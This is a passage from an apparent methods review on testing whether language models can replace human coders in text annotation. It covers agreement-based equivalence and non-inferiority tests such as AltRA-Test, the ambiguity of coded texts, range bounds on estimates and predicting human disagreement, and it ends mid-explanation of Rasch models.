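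The opposite problem arises when the majority of coders is wrong. In research on hate speech, the only coder who recognizes a slur may belong to the group it targets. When the researcher leaves that coder out and compares their label with those of the remaining coders, a model that also misses the slur scores higher than the coder who caught it. Calderon and colleagues suggest three adjustments: give more weight to texts that even one coder flagged, give higher quality scores to coders who are from minorities or more sensitive to offensive language, and change the score so that some labels count more than others.

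These adjustments make the test flexible, but each requires the researcher to decide in advance whose reading should count and by how much. Calderon and colleagues describe the adjustments without trying them on data, so it is unclear how often they would change the test's result.

### The need for shared coders

With three coders, the winning rate can only be 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1. If the model wins against one coder and loses to another, the comparison with the third decides the outcome. More coders would make the result more stable, but three is a common choice because it is the recommended minimum. For example, *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) describes a test with three graduate students, a margin of 0.15 and two samples of 74 and 72 questions.

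Calderon and colleagues advise against using only two coders. Each coder would then be judged only against the other, so the test would show only which of the two the model resembles more.

Whether a model passes also depends on the number of texts. In Calderon and colleagues' data, the best models usually began to pass with fewer than 100 texts at a margin of 0.2, and in half of the data sets they needed fewer than 50. At a margin of 0.1, they typically needed twice as many. A failure with 50 texts may therefore mean only that the sample was too small. The average advantage probability doesn't rise or fall systematically with the number of texts, so it is useful to report when a model fails.

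A more basic limitation is that the researcher has to know which coder labelled which text, and each coder has to label enough texts that others have also labelled. The formulas allow coders to skip some texts, but in many projects each coder labels very few. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) had 288 people rate 10 pairs each. Tests on 10 ratings have so little statistical power that the winning rate would have been uninformative, so the paper reports only the advantage probability. That figure is useful as a description, but it isn't enough on its own to decide whether a model can replace a coder.

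Omar and colleagues found that 11 of the 20 data sets they collected did not meet the requirements of the existing tests. In seven of those 11, nobody had recorded which coder gave which label. In others, thousands of people had labelled a few items each. The group, which includes all three developers of the original test, has since proposed a version that works without shared coders.

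## What happens to a panel's agreement when a model takes one coder's place?

The alternative annotator test compares a model with each coder in turn, while other tests measure agreement across the whole panel. In these tests, the researcher calculates Krippendorff's alpha for a group of human coders, replaces one person's labels with the model's, and calculates alpha again. If alpha barely changes, the model's labels agree with the remaining coders' labels about as well as the person's did.

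How far alpha can move depends on the size of the panel. Three coders form three pairs, and the replacement belongs to two of them. If the model uses each label about as often as people do, then roughly

new alpha = 1/3 × (agreement among people) + 2/3 × (agreement between model and people).

If alpha falls from 0.60 to 0.50 when a model replaces one of three coders, the model's agreement with the other two is only about 0.45. In a panel of 43, the replacement belongs to 42 of 903 pairs, so even a very poor coder hardly changes alpha.

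*Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* reports a simple version of this comparison for student answers in economics and medicine. On 91 of 103 marking criteria, alpha stayed the same or rose when the best combination of model and prompt replaced one human rater. This count does not account for chance, and it covers only the best of many configurations. Two published tests add a margin and a measure of uncertainty to the comparison.

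### The Statistical Turing Test

*Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (He et al.) adapts Alan Turing's 1950 proposal that a machine counts as intelligent if people can't tell its conversation from a person's. In the paper's Statistical Turing Test, a model passes if including it in the panel leaves the panel's agreement practically unchanged.

They replace each human coder in turn, so a panel of 19 people yields 19 mixed panels. They use a bootstrap to estimate how much alpha varies by chance. A computer draws texts at random from the sample, putting each one back before drawing the next, so some texts appear more than once and others not at all. It calculates alpha for this new sample and repeats the process, for example 300 times. The bootstrap is paired, meaning that the human panel and the mixed panels always use the same draw, so a batch of hard texts affects all of them.

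The next step is a pair of one-sided tests. The primer *Equivalence Tests* explains that the null hypothesis is that a difference at least as large as the margin exists. One test checks whether the data rule out the model lowering alpha by the margin or more, and the other whether they rule out it raising alpha by that much. The model passes only if both p-values are below 0.05.

He and colleagues take the margin from a second group of people who labelled the same items:

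margin = (alpha of group A − alpha of group B) × fraction,

where the fraction might be 0.5 or 0.8. The idea is that a model may disturb agreement about as much as a change of people would. That is reasonable, but the difference between two groups' alphas is partly luck. If the groups happen to agree equally well, the margin is zero and no model can pass.

Only two of the 11 public data sets that He and colleagues considered met the requirements. MovieLens contains people's ratings of films from 1 to 5. In the PolitiFact data, crowd workers rated the truth of politicians' statements about COVID-19 on a three-level scale. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, labelled 100 items from each data set. As a control, the researchers also replaced people's labels with random ones.

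| | MovieLens | PolitiFact |
|---|---|---|
| Coders in the panel | 19 | 43 |
| Alpha, people only | 0.199 | 0.098 |
| Alpha with GPT-4o mini | 0.199 | 0.100 |
| Alpha with random labels | 0.164 | 0.090 |
| Margin | 0.025 | 0.034 |
| p-value for GPT-4o mini | 0.004 | 0.155 |
| p-value for random labels | 0.505 | 0.092 |

GPT-4o mini passed on MovieLens and failed on PolitiFact. He and colleagues attribute the failure to the difficulty of fact-checking, which requires knowledge of the subject and of politics. They also write that replacing a coder with the model lowered reliability, but in their own averages alpha was 0.002 higher with the model than without it.

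### Why the failure on PolitiFact doesn't show a difference

A model can fail an equivalence test because it changes the panel's agreement, or because the data are too noisy to rule out a change, so a failed test alone does not show that the model changes agreement. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, warn against the opposite mistake of reading a non-significant difference as proof of "no difference".

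A confidence interval helps distinguish a model that lowers agreement from one whose effect is uncertain. Suppose the margin is 0.03. If the 90% interval for the change in alpha runs from −0.08 to −0.04, the model fails the equivalence test because it lowers agreement by more than the margin. If the interval runs from −0.04 to 0.04, the model also fails, but the change could well be zero. The PolitiFact result looks like the second case.

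The p-values are also a problem, because He and colleagues put the resampled alphas into a t-test as if each were a separate observation, when a researcher can generate any number of them from the same 100 items. If alpha varies by 0.05 from one resample to the next, their formula gives a standard error of about 0.004 with 300 resamples and 0.0004 with 30,000, although nobody has labelled another text. With enough resamples, any average difference smaller than the margin becomes significant. He and colleagues noticed that the p-values on MovieLens tended to fall as they added resamples and took this as a sign of stability, but it could equally be a result of the formula.

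Each reported p-value is also an average over ten runs, and an average of p-values is not itself a p-value. On PolitiFact, the margin had a mean of 0.034 and a standard deviation of 0.030 across runs. Some runs probably had a margin close to zero, which would have raised the average p-value.

The control with random labels is the most worrying part of the table. On PolitiFact, random labels lowered alpha by only 0.008, far less than the margin of 0.034, and came closer to passing than GPT-4o mini did. With 43 coders, replacing one with random labels barely changes alpha. Medical researchers guard against a similar problem when they compare a new treatment with an established one. *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions* (Axelsson, 2025) describes a common rule that the margin should be at most half of the established treatment's advantage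 over a placebo, cautiously estimated. If random labels are the placebo, the margin on PolitiFact should be at most about 0.004.

The pass on MovieLens is more convincing because random labels lowered alpha there by more than the margin. But people rate films by taste, without a codebook, so the result is weak evidence about coding texts for a construct.

### AltRA-Test

Omar and colleagues keep the idea of substitution but change the resampling, the margin and the question. Their AltRA-Test needs at least three human labels per text, but these don't have to come from the same people for every text. The test therefore suits projects like *STATe-of-Thoughts*, in which each person rated only a few pairs, as long as at least three people rated every pair.

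In each round of the bootstrap, a computer draws texts with replacement, picks three human labels for each drawn text, and replaces one of the three at random with the model's label. It then calculates alpha for the human labels and for the mixed labels. The gap is

gap = alpha of the mixed panel − alpha of the human panel,

and the margin is

margin = 0.1 × (1 − alpha of the human panel).

After 300 rounds, the researcher has 300 values of gap plus margin. The model passes if the 5th percentile of these values is above zero, meaning that the loss of agreement stays within the margin in about 95% of the rounds. Running more resamples makes this percentile more precise but doesn't make a pass easier, because the researcher reads the percentile directly from the resamples. Omar and colleagues prove that, as the number of texts grows, the probability of passing an unacceptable model is at most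 5%.

The quantity 1 − alpha measures how much the coders disagree, so the margin allows disagreement to grow by a tenth. The panel's alpha may fall by 0.04 if human alpha is 0.60, but by only 0.01 if human alpha is 0.90. The margin shrinks in proportion for larger panels, because one replacement matters less. The table shows the consequences for panels of three, assuming that the model and the random labels use each category as often as people do.

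| Human alpha | Margin | Lowest acceptable panel alpha | Model's own agreement with people at that point | Panel alpha with random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.30 |
| 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| 0.05 | 0.095 | −0.045 | −0.09 | 0.02 |

In the last row, random labels are well within the margin. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, a model that gave random labels never passed the test when human alpha was above 0.1. It passed 6 to 12% of the time when alpha was between 0.05 and 0.1, and 62 to 92% of the time when alpha was below 0.05. They therefore recommend the test only when human alpha is at least 0.2. Even at that level the requirement is weak, since a model whose agreement with the coders is 0.08 is right at the limit.

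A margin that grows with disagreement between coders suits constructs on which careful people differ, but it also makes the test easier to pass when the coders are careless. Axelsson warns that sloppy treatment in a medical trial hides real differences between treatments. Careless coding has a similar effect, because it both lowers the standard the model must meet and widens the margin. Studies therefore need to report human alpha next to the result, as Omar and colleagues ask.

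Axelsson also warns that standards can slip over a series of comparisons. Suppose a panel with an alpha of 0.60 accepts a model that lowers it to 0.56, and the researcher then uses the mixed panel as the standard for the next model. Two more losses of the maximum allowed size would lower alpha to 0.47, even though every model passed. Researchers should test each new model against human coders.

Because alpha corrects for chance, AltRA-Test works much better for rare categories than the unweighted leave-one-out test. In a panel of three, the earlier model that passed by answering "no" to all 100 comments, including the 5 about purity, would lower alpha from 1 to about 0.48. It would fail AltRA-Test, because the margin is zero when people agree perfectly.

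### Simulations with known answers

With real texts, there is usually no independent way to tell whether a model should have passed. Omar and colleagues therefore simulated coding tasks with four categories, in which they knew the right label for every item and set how often the people and the model got it wrong. They counted how often models passed when they were more accurate than the people, and how often they passed when they were less accurate.

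With 200 items, 98% of the better models passed and about 1% of the worse ones. With 100 items, 88% of the better models passed, which is why the recommended minimum is 100 texts. The results barely changed when each simulated coder labelled only one item. For yes/no labels, however, only 82% of the better models passed even with 200 items, so researchers who code whether a construct is present need larger samples.

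Omar and colleagues ran the leave-one-out test and the Statistical Turing Test on the same simulated data. To make the comparison fair, they used a version of the Turing test that penalizes only a loss of agreement, and tried many margins for each test. At margins where fewer than 5% of worse models passed, AltRA-Test passed more of the better models than either of the other tests, especially in small samples. They suggest that AltRA-Test uses the data better because it pools all the coders instead of splitting the labels by person.

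This is good evidence for a well-defined task, but it comes from the test's developers, who also used these simulations to choose the value of 0.1 in the margin. The test's advantage over the leave-one-out test was smaller when they generated labels in other ways.

The two tests often give different results on real data. Nine of the study's data sets met the requirements of the leave-one-out test, giving 94 combinations of model and data set. The two tests gave the same result for 68 of them. Of the 94 combinations, 44 passed AltRA-Test and 42 passed the leave-one-out test at a margin of 0.1, but often not the same ones. For irony in short texts, nine of 11 models passed AltRA-Test and none passed the leave-one-out test. For the safety of chatbot conversations, four passed AltRA-Test and nine passed the leave-one-out test. Researchers should therefore choose the test before they see the labels.

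### Pass rates on 20 data sets

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 data sets, 12 of text and 8 of images, audio or video. Eleven models were open, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and seven were commercial, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra. With a standard prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and data set (35.3%). With each model's best prompt, they passed in 95 (47.3%). The second figure somewhat overstates the models' performance because it counts only the best of up to five prompts.

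Both figures include five image, audio and video data sets on which human alpha was below the recommended minimum of 0.2. These data sets account for 39 of the 201 combinations, and a pass on them shows little more than that one noisy label can replace another.

The average also conceals large differences between tasks. The table gives the panel's alpha with the standard prompt for six text data sets.

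| Data set | What people coded | Human alpha | With the best model | With the worst model | Models that passed with their best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEBaB | Stars for a restaurant | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.77 | All |
| Scruples | Moral judgement of an anecdote | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.08 | Some |
| EPIC | Irony | 0.20 | 0.24 | −0.06 | Most |
| Measuring Hate Speech | Severity of hate speech | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.27 | None |
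| Persuasion | Persuasiveness | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.01 | None |
| Loneliness | Intensity of loneliness | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.18 | None |

These scores make weak models look better than they are, because each panel still includes two people. For panels of three coders, the scores imply that the best model's own agreement with people was about 0.83 on CEBaB, 0.47 on Loneliness and 0.12 on Persuasion.

On CEBaB, even a model with 3 billion parameters agreed with the coders better than they agreed with one another. Restaurant reviewers usually make it plain whether they liked the food. The three coders of the loneliness data agreed unusually well on a five-point scale, so they had a clear shared idea of what counted as mild or severe. The models were given the guidelines but evidently didn't apply the scale in the same way. Five worked examples raised the panel's alpha from 0.32 to 0.59 with GPT-5.6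 Terra and from 0.57 to 0.69 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, though a pass required about 0.89. These gains suggest that the models fell short partly because they hadn't learned how these coders used the scale.

Models can fail the test even when human agreement is low, as they did on persuasion. People agreed only weakly about which arguments were persuasive, but they did share some standard, which the models mostly failed to match. With five examples, the best panel reached an agreement of 0.27, and Omar and colleagues still report no pass. This complicates the pattern that Nakamura and colleagues found in political texts, where models came closest to human agreement on the concepts that people coded least reliably.

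The choice of model mattered most on tasks between these extremes. For moral judgements, Gemini 3.1 Pro raised the panel's alpha from 0.38 to 0.45, while the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 lowered it to 0.08. With its best prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed the test on 16 of the 20 data sets, compared with eight of 17 each for GPT-5.6 Terra and the much smaller open model Gemma 3 12B.

One of the image data sets has known answers to check against. It contains small pictures of ten kinds of object, such as animals and vehicles, which people labelled with 94% accuracy. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people, eight passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. That is an impressive match, but it is much easier to settle whether a picture shows a cat than whether a post expresses loneliness.

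### When to test for non-inferiority and when for equivalence

AltRA-Test is a non-inferiority test, so a model that raises the panel's agreement passes. In 49 of the 71 passes with the standard prompt, alpha was higher with the model than without it, and in 12 others it was lower but within the margin. A model can fail the Statistical Turing Test, by contrast, because it agrees with the coders too well.

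Non-inferiority is the right standard when a study needs one label per text, for example to estimate how often politicians moralize. The researcher wants to capture what the coders have in common, and has no reason to reject a model that does so more consistently than they do. A small loss of agreement may also be acceptable because the model is much cheaper.

Equivalence makes more sense when differences between people are part of what the researcher is studying. If a third of readers find a joke offensive, a model that always gives the majority's answer will raise agreement and hide the minority's reaction. For such studies, Omar and colleagues offer an equivalence version of AltRA-Test, in which the gap must lie within the margin in both directions.

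The equivalence version needs far more data. Omar and colleagues widened its margin slightly, to 0.125 times human disagreement, and simulated models exactly as accurate as the people. Only 7% of them passed with 100 items, 36% with 200 and 52% with 300. A failure at these sample sizes is therefore very weak evidence that the model differs from people. A pass doesn't show that the model reproduces the spread of human opinion on a text, because the model gives only one label per text and the test doesn't check for that spread.

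### Smaller groups of coders

A panel drawn from everyone mostly reflects the largest group. Omar and colleagues simulated two groups of coders who had different right answers for the same items. Models that followed the larger group usually passed the test, sometimes even when they were less accurate than the coders. When the larger group dominated, models that followed the smaller group rarely passed, even if they matched its answers closely.

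The group-wise version of the test prevents the majority from outvoting a minority. The researcher draws panels only from one group's labels, calculates human alpha and the margin within that group, and repeats the test for each of the other groups. A model might have to pass in all groups, or in those that matter most to the study. Each group must supply at least three labels per text.

Omar and colleagues applied this version to 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people had rated for safety. Four models passed when all the raters were included. When the researchers split the raters into 13 overlapping groups by age, education, gender and race, only Gemma 3 12B passed in all of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra failed only among the 22 Latinx raters, and GPT-5.6 Luna failed in that group and two others.

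All of these failures were narrow, and some may be due to chance. If a good model had a 90% chance of passing in each of 13 independent groups, it would pass in all of them only 25% of the time. Human alpha was also below 0.2 in eight of the groups, so the test was hardly suitable there according to its developers' advice. The results are a better reason to collect more labels from Latinx raters than to conclude that the three models misjudge what those raters consider unsafe.

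### Errors that people and the model share

Suppose 30 of 100 passages moralize, but the coders recognize only the 20 that do so explicitly. A model that misses the same ten passages leaves the panel's alpha at 1 and passes the test. The study's estimate is then that 20% of the passages moralize, instead of 30%. A better model would identify all 30, but it would fail the test because its disagreement with the human coders on ten passages would lower alpha to about 0.81.

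No test that uses the panel as its standard can detect errors that the model shares with the panel, whether it compares coders individually or together. Omar and colleagues acknowledge this limit but report that AltRA-Test performs well under shared bias. In their simulation, people and models tended to choose the same wrong label when they erred. Of the models that erred more often than the people, only 2% passed. The test can therefore still screen out models that make more errors than the coders, but a model that passes will repeat the errors it shares with them throughout the texts it labels.

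When only the simulated human coders had the bias, 91% of the better models passed AltRA-Test. The other 9% failed partly because they avoided the coders' mistakes. In the same setting, the leave-one-out test wrongly passed 18% of the worse models.

To find shared errors, a researcher needs evidence from outside the panel, such as the experts' recheck that found missed moralizations in the German project.

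## What does a disagreement mean when careful human coders also disagree?

The experts who rechecked the German passages could call the earlier labels mistakes because those cases were clear under the project's definition of moralizing. Other texts are ambiguous even to a coder who knows the definition well. For example, Nakamura and colleagues coded a party manifesto's claim that nobody needs a safety net "unless you've turned the health system into a highwire act". One careful coder could read this as moral criticism of a government that endangers families, and another as a vividly worded complaint about bad management.

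When a model and a person label a text differently, the model may be wrong, the person may be wrong, or the text and the codebook may allow both labels. An agreement score counts all three as the same disagreement. A better model can avoid the model's errors, and a second reading can correct the person's, but neither helps when both labels are allowed.

### Noise or information

Researchers have long treated disagreement between coders as noise, and removed it by taking a majority vote or letting an expert decide. This works well against carelessness if every text has a right label. For example, if three coders each choose that label 80% of the time, independently of one another, the majority will choose it about 90% of the time.

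Another view is that disagreement can be information about the text, the codebook or the coders. Nakamura and colleagues cite *Truth Is a Lie* by Aroyo and Welty (2015) for the argument that attentive coders may disagree because the text or the task is ambiguous. People disagree even about which part of speech a word is. Plank (2022) calls such disagreement human label variation, and puts "problem" in quotation marks in the paper's title. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) cites Plank for the point that disagreement can reflect diverse views. It also cites several analyses that attribute most disagreement to systematic causes such as ambiguity and context, rather than carelessness.

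Researchers who take this view keep more than the winning label. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) lists some options: recording the distribution of the coders' labels, each coder's confidence, or each coder's second choice. *Wisdom of the Crowd, Without the Crowd* (2025) describes a tension between building data sets that produce accurate models and ones that preserve different perspectives.

In the same dataset, some disagreements between coders can come from mistakes and others from text that supports more than one reading. A majority vote removes both kinds. When Nakamura and colleagues compared models with the majority label of their three coders instead of with each coder separately, alpha rose by 0.08 on average. The vote may have removed mistakes, but it may also have overruled a coder whose reading was just as defensible.

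### Texts that divide people also divide models

Nakamura and colleagues tested whether models and people have trouble with the same texts. They set aside one of their three coders at a time and called a text clear if the other two gave it the same label and ambiguous if they didn't. Then they compared each model's label with the set-aside coder's label. In the seven studies with more reliable human coding, the models matched that coder on about 89% of the clear texts and 66% of the ambiguous ones. In the other seven, the figures were 81% and 65%.

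The models also disagreed more with one another on these texts. Nakamura and colleagues measured this with Gini impurity. If p is the share of models that answer "yes",

Gini impurity = 2 × p × (1 − p).

This measure is the chance that two models drawn at random (the same one may be drawn twice) give different labels. It is 0 if all 13 models agree, 0.14 if one differs, 0.26 if two do, and at most 0.5. In the more reliable studies, it averaged 0.075 for texts on which all three people agreed and 0.250 for the other texts. The rise was similar in the less reliable studies, from 0.085 to 0.239.

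Changing the prompt had a similar effect. The team gave seven open models 64 versions of each prompt, with and without parts such as the classification rules. Again in the more reliable studies, the impurity across Gemma 3 27B's 64 answers averaged 0.058 on texts that people agreed about and 0.157 on texts they disagreed about. Mistral 7B, the weakest model, changed its answers about equally often on both kinds of text, so its instability did not help identify ambiguous texts.

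The same pattern appears with other coders. In an earlier study of nostalgia in political language, which had its own codebook and four coders, the models' impurity rose from 0.163 to 0.304 on sentences that had divided the coders. Specialists also agreed much less on texts that split the models.

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that much of the disagreement reflects ambiguity in the text or the codebook rather than errors by the model. Their results show that some texts are harder than others for nearly everyone, but a hard text can still have only one right label. Suppose that 80% of texts are easy, and every coder and model has a 97% chance of labeling each one correctly. The other 20% are hard, and the chance falls to 55%. If mistakes are independent, a model will match the third coder on 89% of the texts where the other two agree and 64% of the texts where they split. These figures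 are almost the same as the real ones, although no text in the example is ambiguous.

The test therefore can't distinguish an ambiguous text from a difficult one. To tell them apart, someone has to read the text and judge whether the codebook permits both labels.

### What a clearer codebook can settle

Rewriting the codebook gives more direct evidence, because agreement should improve if vague rules caused the disagreement. Nakamura and colleagues tried this with a study of the advice American officials gave during Cold War crises. The task was to decide whether a passage dealt with the adversary's domestic politics. The new codebook had clearer definitions, explicit rules on what to include and exclude, and guidance for passages that mixed political and military matters.

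When the three researchers coded the same 100 texts again with a new codebook, their alpha rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Most of the recent models also agreed more closely with them, and several reached an alpha between 0.54 and 0.64, so much of the original disagreement was avoidable. But Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B did worse with the new codebook, perhaps because small models handle longer and more complicated instructions poorly.

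The researchers may have improved partly through practice, since they had already seen the texts and had written the new rules themselves. Practice can't explain why the models improved, because a model retains nothing from its earlier coding. Still, the new rules may suit these 100 texts better than fresh ones.

Higher agreement can also make labels less valid. A rule to label every unclear passage "no" would make coders agree more often, but it might exclude passages that fit the concept. That doesn't seem to have happened here, since the researchers' new labels differed from the original study's labels no more often than they differed from one another. The results for crowd workers are less reassuring. With the new codebook, their labels became clearly more uniform, but their agreement with the researchers rose by only about 5 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

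An unwritten rule is only one possible reason a model disagrees with experts. Fusaroli also mentions gaps in the coding scheme and cases that can't be decided from the text. A better codebook can supply missing rules and fill gaps, but it won't help with undecidable cases unless the researcher is willing to impose an answer.

### When models are wrong together

The three causes of a mismatch can be hard to tell apart, but sometimes the evidence points to the model. Ngo, Rollet and colleagues studied moments in conversation when a listener signals trouble and the speaker has to repair the misunderstanding, in *Human vs LLM in Conversational Repair Annotation*. Their human coders reached considerable reliability, but the models' labels aligned only weakly with theirs, especially in recognizing the signal of trouble. If people can agree on the cases, ambiguity is a poor explanation for the models'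 failure to match them. It is also a poor explanation for the loneliness data, where the human coders had an alpha of 0.90 and no model could replace one of them.

When human coders often disagree, their level of agreement can be a misleading standard for judging a model. The model can match it by reading ambiguous texts as sensibly as they do, or just by making as many mistakes as they do.

Agreement among models doesn't show that they are right either, because models trained on similar texts can learn the same wrong association. Most of the models in Haman's benchmark took the mocking post about a mindfulness exercise for praise, so a majority vote would have produced the wrong label. In Nakamura and colleagues' results, on the texts that divided the models least, the models agreed with one another 99% of the time but with the specialists only about 90% of the time. The three researchers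 agreed with the specialists no more often than the models did, so the gap isn't unique to models.

Nakamura and colleagues recommend that people first code a small random sample and then focus on texts where the models disagree, since these are most likely to reveal weaknesses in the codebook. This second step is an efficient way to find ambiguity, but it misses texts on which all the models make the same mistake, so the random sample remains essential.

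### If human labels are no longer the standard

*AI and Research Methods*, a survey of how political scientists use language models, argues that hand-coded labels become a less secure standard as models match or exceed people on some tasks. Construct validity and robustness then matter more, but researchers still need something to compare a model's labels with.

In *What To Do When Your LLM is Not State of the Art*, a talk on yes/no labels, Bisbee and Spirling (2025) ask whether a model's errors would change a study's conclusion, and find that they rarely would. To check a particular study, they want a sample of "gold standard" labels from either people or the most advanced model available.

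They tried this on tweets from 11 countries in Törnberg's study, where a politician's party is a matter of record, and on social media posts that people had coded for offensiveness. Coding offensiveness was harder. People had called 28% of the posts offensive. Three models from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 families flagged about 15% of the posts that people considered inoffensive and missed between 34% and 42% of the offensive ones. At GPT-3.5 Turbo's error rates, the model would flag about 27% of all posts, close to the human figure, but people had called only about 60% of those posts offensive.

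Bisbee and Spirling correct a regression for the two error rates, but they warn that the correction can fail or inflate the estimate when, as here, the error rate depends on the true label. The correction also counts every mismatch with the standard as the model's mistake. That is right for a politician's party, but some mismatches over offensiveness may involve posts that people would also have disagreed about. If so, the error rate partly measures whose opinion the researcher chose as the standard.

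Using a leading model as the standard has a similar weakness. It shows how far a cheaper model's labels depart from a better model's, which helps in deciding whether the cheaper one is good enough, but it can't reveal a mistake that both models make. Bisbee and Spirling wrote a later working paper, *What to do when humans are no longer the gold standard* (2026). Nakamura and colleagues cite it among works that question whether human labels are free of error, and as an example of testing how sensitive a result is to labelling errors that aren't random.

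### Reporting a range

Nakamura and colleagues drop the assumption that every text has a right label. Their ambiguity-aware bounds give the lowest and highest results that defensible labels could produce. For the share of texts that are positive, the limits are

lowest share = clear positives / all texts

highest share = (clear positives + ambiguous texts) / all texts.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 texts are ambiguous and 200 of the other 900 are positive. The share of positive texts is 20% if all the ambiguous texts count as negative and 30% if they all count as positive. The researcher reports that the share lies between 20% and 30%, and doesn't have to defend a label for any of the ambiguous texts.

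Nobody can read every text in a large collection to find the ambiguous ones, so Nakamura and colleagues use disagreement among models as a first guess and correct it by having people read a random sample. Suppose the models disagree on 150 of 1,000 texts, and people read 200 texts chosen at random. Of these 200, 15 texts that the models disagreed about are clear, and 5 that they agreed about are ambiguous. Each text in the sample represents five in the collection, so the estimate is 150 − 75 + 25 = 100 ambiguous texts. This makes the range 10 percentage points wide.

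The simple formula also assumes that clear texts are labeled correctly. In a more general version, people correct any wrong labels they find in the sample, and the calculation extends these corrections to the whole collection. Nakamura and colleagues advise counting a text as ambiguous when in doubt, because missing an ambiguous text can make the range too narrow, while including a clear one only makes it wider than necessary.

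For comparisons between groups, the range can be much wider. Suppose the 1,000 texts come equally from two groups of speakers, A and B, and each group has 50 ambiguous texts:

| | Texts | Clear positives | Ambiguous | Lowest share | Highest share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 500 | 120 | 50 | 24% | 34% |
| Group B | 500 | 80 | 50 | 16% | 26% |

The difference between A and B could be anywhere from −2 points (24% − 26%) to 18 points (34% − 16%), so we can no longer tell which group uses the rhetoric more, even though A has 50% more clear cases.

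These extremes arise only if the ambiguous texts count as negative in one group and positive in the other. If all 100 count as negative, or all 100 as positive, the difference is 8 points. The full range may therefore be too wide if the ambiguous texts in both groups are alike. In that case, the researcher could state two or three readings of the codebook and report the result under each.

But ambiguous texts often differ from one another, as Nakamura and colleagues' own application shows. They returned to the study of climate change at the United Nations, which had found that the five permanent members of the Security Council are more likely to frame it as a security issue and small island states less likely. The study's definition of this framing combines the language of existential threat with the idea that the Security Council has jurisdiction. In one ambiguous speech, the Maldives describes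 a threat to its people's survival but doesn't mention the Council. Coders will reject such passages if they require both elements and accept them if a threat to survival is enough. This choice could easily affect how island states' speeches are coded more than it affects other states' speeches.

The three researchers read 200 randomly chosen passages and, after a final review by one of them, classified 24 as ambiguous. Seven open models labelled all 4,525 passages. The resulting bounds were wide enough that a different choice of defensible labels could reverse the sign of an estimated coefficient. The usual regression on the models' labels and a version corrected with human labels both gave much more precise results, partly because both assume that each passage has one right label.

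The bounds are themselves partly subjective, since people can disagree about whether a second label is defensible, and here one researcher made the final decision. They also become useless if too many texts are ambiguous. Nakamura and colleagues recommend them only for the ambiguity that remains after researchers improve the codebook.

### When the coders are different people

A clearer codebook helps less with constructs such as offensiveness. Two coders may understand the question the same way and still disagree about whether a joke is offensive, because one of them belongs to the group it is about. A researcher could write a rule that posts with certain slurs are offensive, and the coders would then agree. But the labels would show whether posts contain those slurs, which may not be what the researcher wanted to know.

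If a researcher wants to know how people react to a text, a single label can leave out most of the answer. Suppose 10% of readers found each of 1,000 jokes offensive in 2010, and 45% find each one offensive today. The majority label is "not offensive" for every joke in both years, so a study based on majority labels would find no change. A study could detect the change by recording the share of coders who chose each label.

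A model that predicts this share well could be very useful, since collecting many human labels for every text is expensive. Ni and colleagues tested how well models from 2024 and early 2025, with between 8 billion and 671 billion parameters, can do this. They used posts that several people had labelled for hate speech or emotion, and chatbot answers that people had compared for helpfulness. They gave each model the original guidelines and asked it what proportion of people would give the positive label.

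On random samples, the models predicted only roughly which texts would divide people. The correlation between predicted and actual disagreement averaged about 0.37 for hate speech and 0.14 to 0.18 for helpfulness, depending on the type of model. For each task, Ni and colleagues also selected up to 200 texts on which the minority made up between a third and a half of the coders. Without worked examples, the models' predicted shares were off by 19 to 29 percentage points on average. A fixed answer of 50% would never be off by more than 17 points on these texts. It would do badly on ordinary texts, but the comparison shows that the models often failed to identify contested ones.

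Larger models were much better at predicting the majority label but only slightly better at predicting how human coders split on contested texts. Training models to reason made them worse at predicting the split. Ni and colleagues compared reasoning models, which are trained on tasks with answers that a program can check, such as mathematics and coding, with ordinary models built on the same foundations. On contested texts, the reasoning models came closer to the human shares in only 18% of comparisons. Having them reason for longer didn't reliably help.

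Asking ordinary models to think step by step improved their predictions in 70% of comparisons, so reasoning itself doesn't seem to be the problem. Ni and colleagues read a sample of 40 cases and found that the reasoning model's output usually relied on the assumption that everyone would apply the guidelines in the same way, while the ordinary model's output took people's different backgrounds into account. They suggest that training on problems with one right answer encourages that assumption. The result is a reason for caution because most leading models are now trained to reason, but it doesn't show how well the models of late 2026 predict disagreement.

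Later work by Kulmizev and colleagues (2026), cited in *Beyond Hard Labels*, also found that models' labels only partly reproduced patterns of human disagreement and differed from model to model. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) finds a similar limitation when models label emotions.

Researchers sometimes run a model several times and treat the spread of its answers as if it came from several people. Ni and colleagues found that this works badly. In 98% of comparisons on contested texts, asking the model directly for the proportion matched the human shares better than counting ten of its answers did. Small models trained on thousands of human labels did better still on most tasks. A researcher who needs to know how opinion is divided therefore still has to ask people. If groups may differ, the researcher has to ask enough people in each group to run tests such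 as the group-wise version of AltRA-Test.

### Separating the rater from the text

A model may also differ from people because it labels comments hateful on less evidence. An agreement score mixes this difference with misreadings. Rasch models, which come from educational testing, separate the two. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) applied them to 50,070 social media comments that more than 11,000 people had rated on ten questions, such as whether a comment is insulting, is dehumanizing or calls for violence.

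Suppose a rater is choosing between two neighbouring answers, such as "agree" and "strongly agree". The model assumes that

log odds of the more hateful answer = hatefulness of the comment − difficulty of the question − severity of the rater − threshold for that answer.

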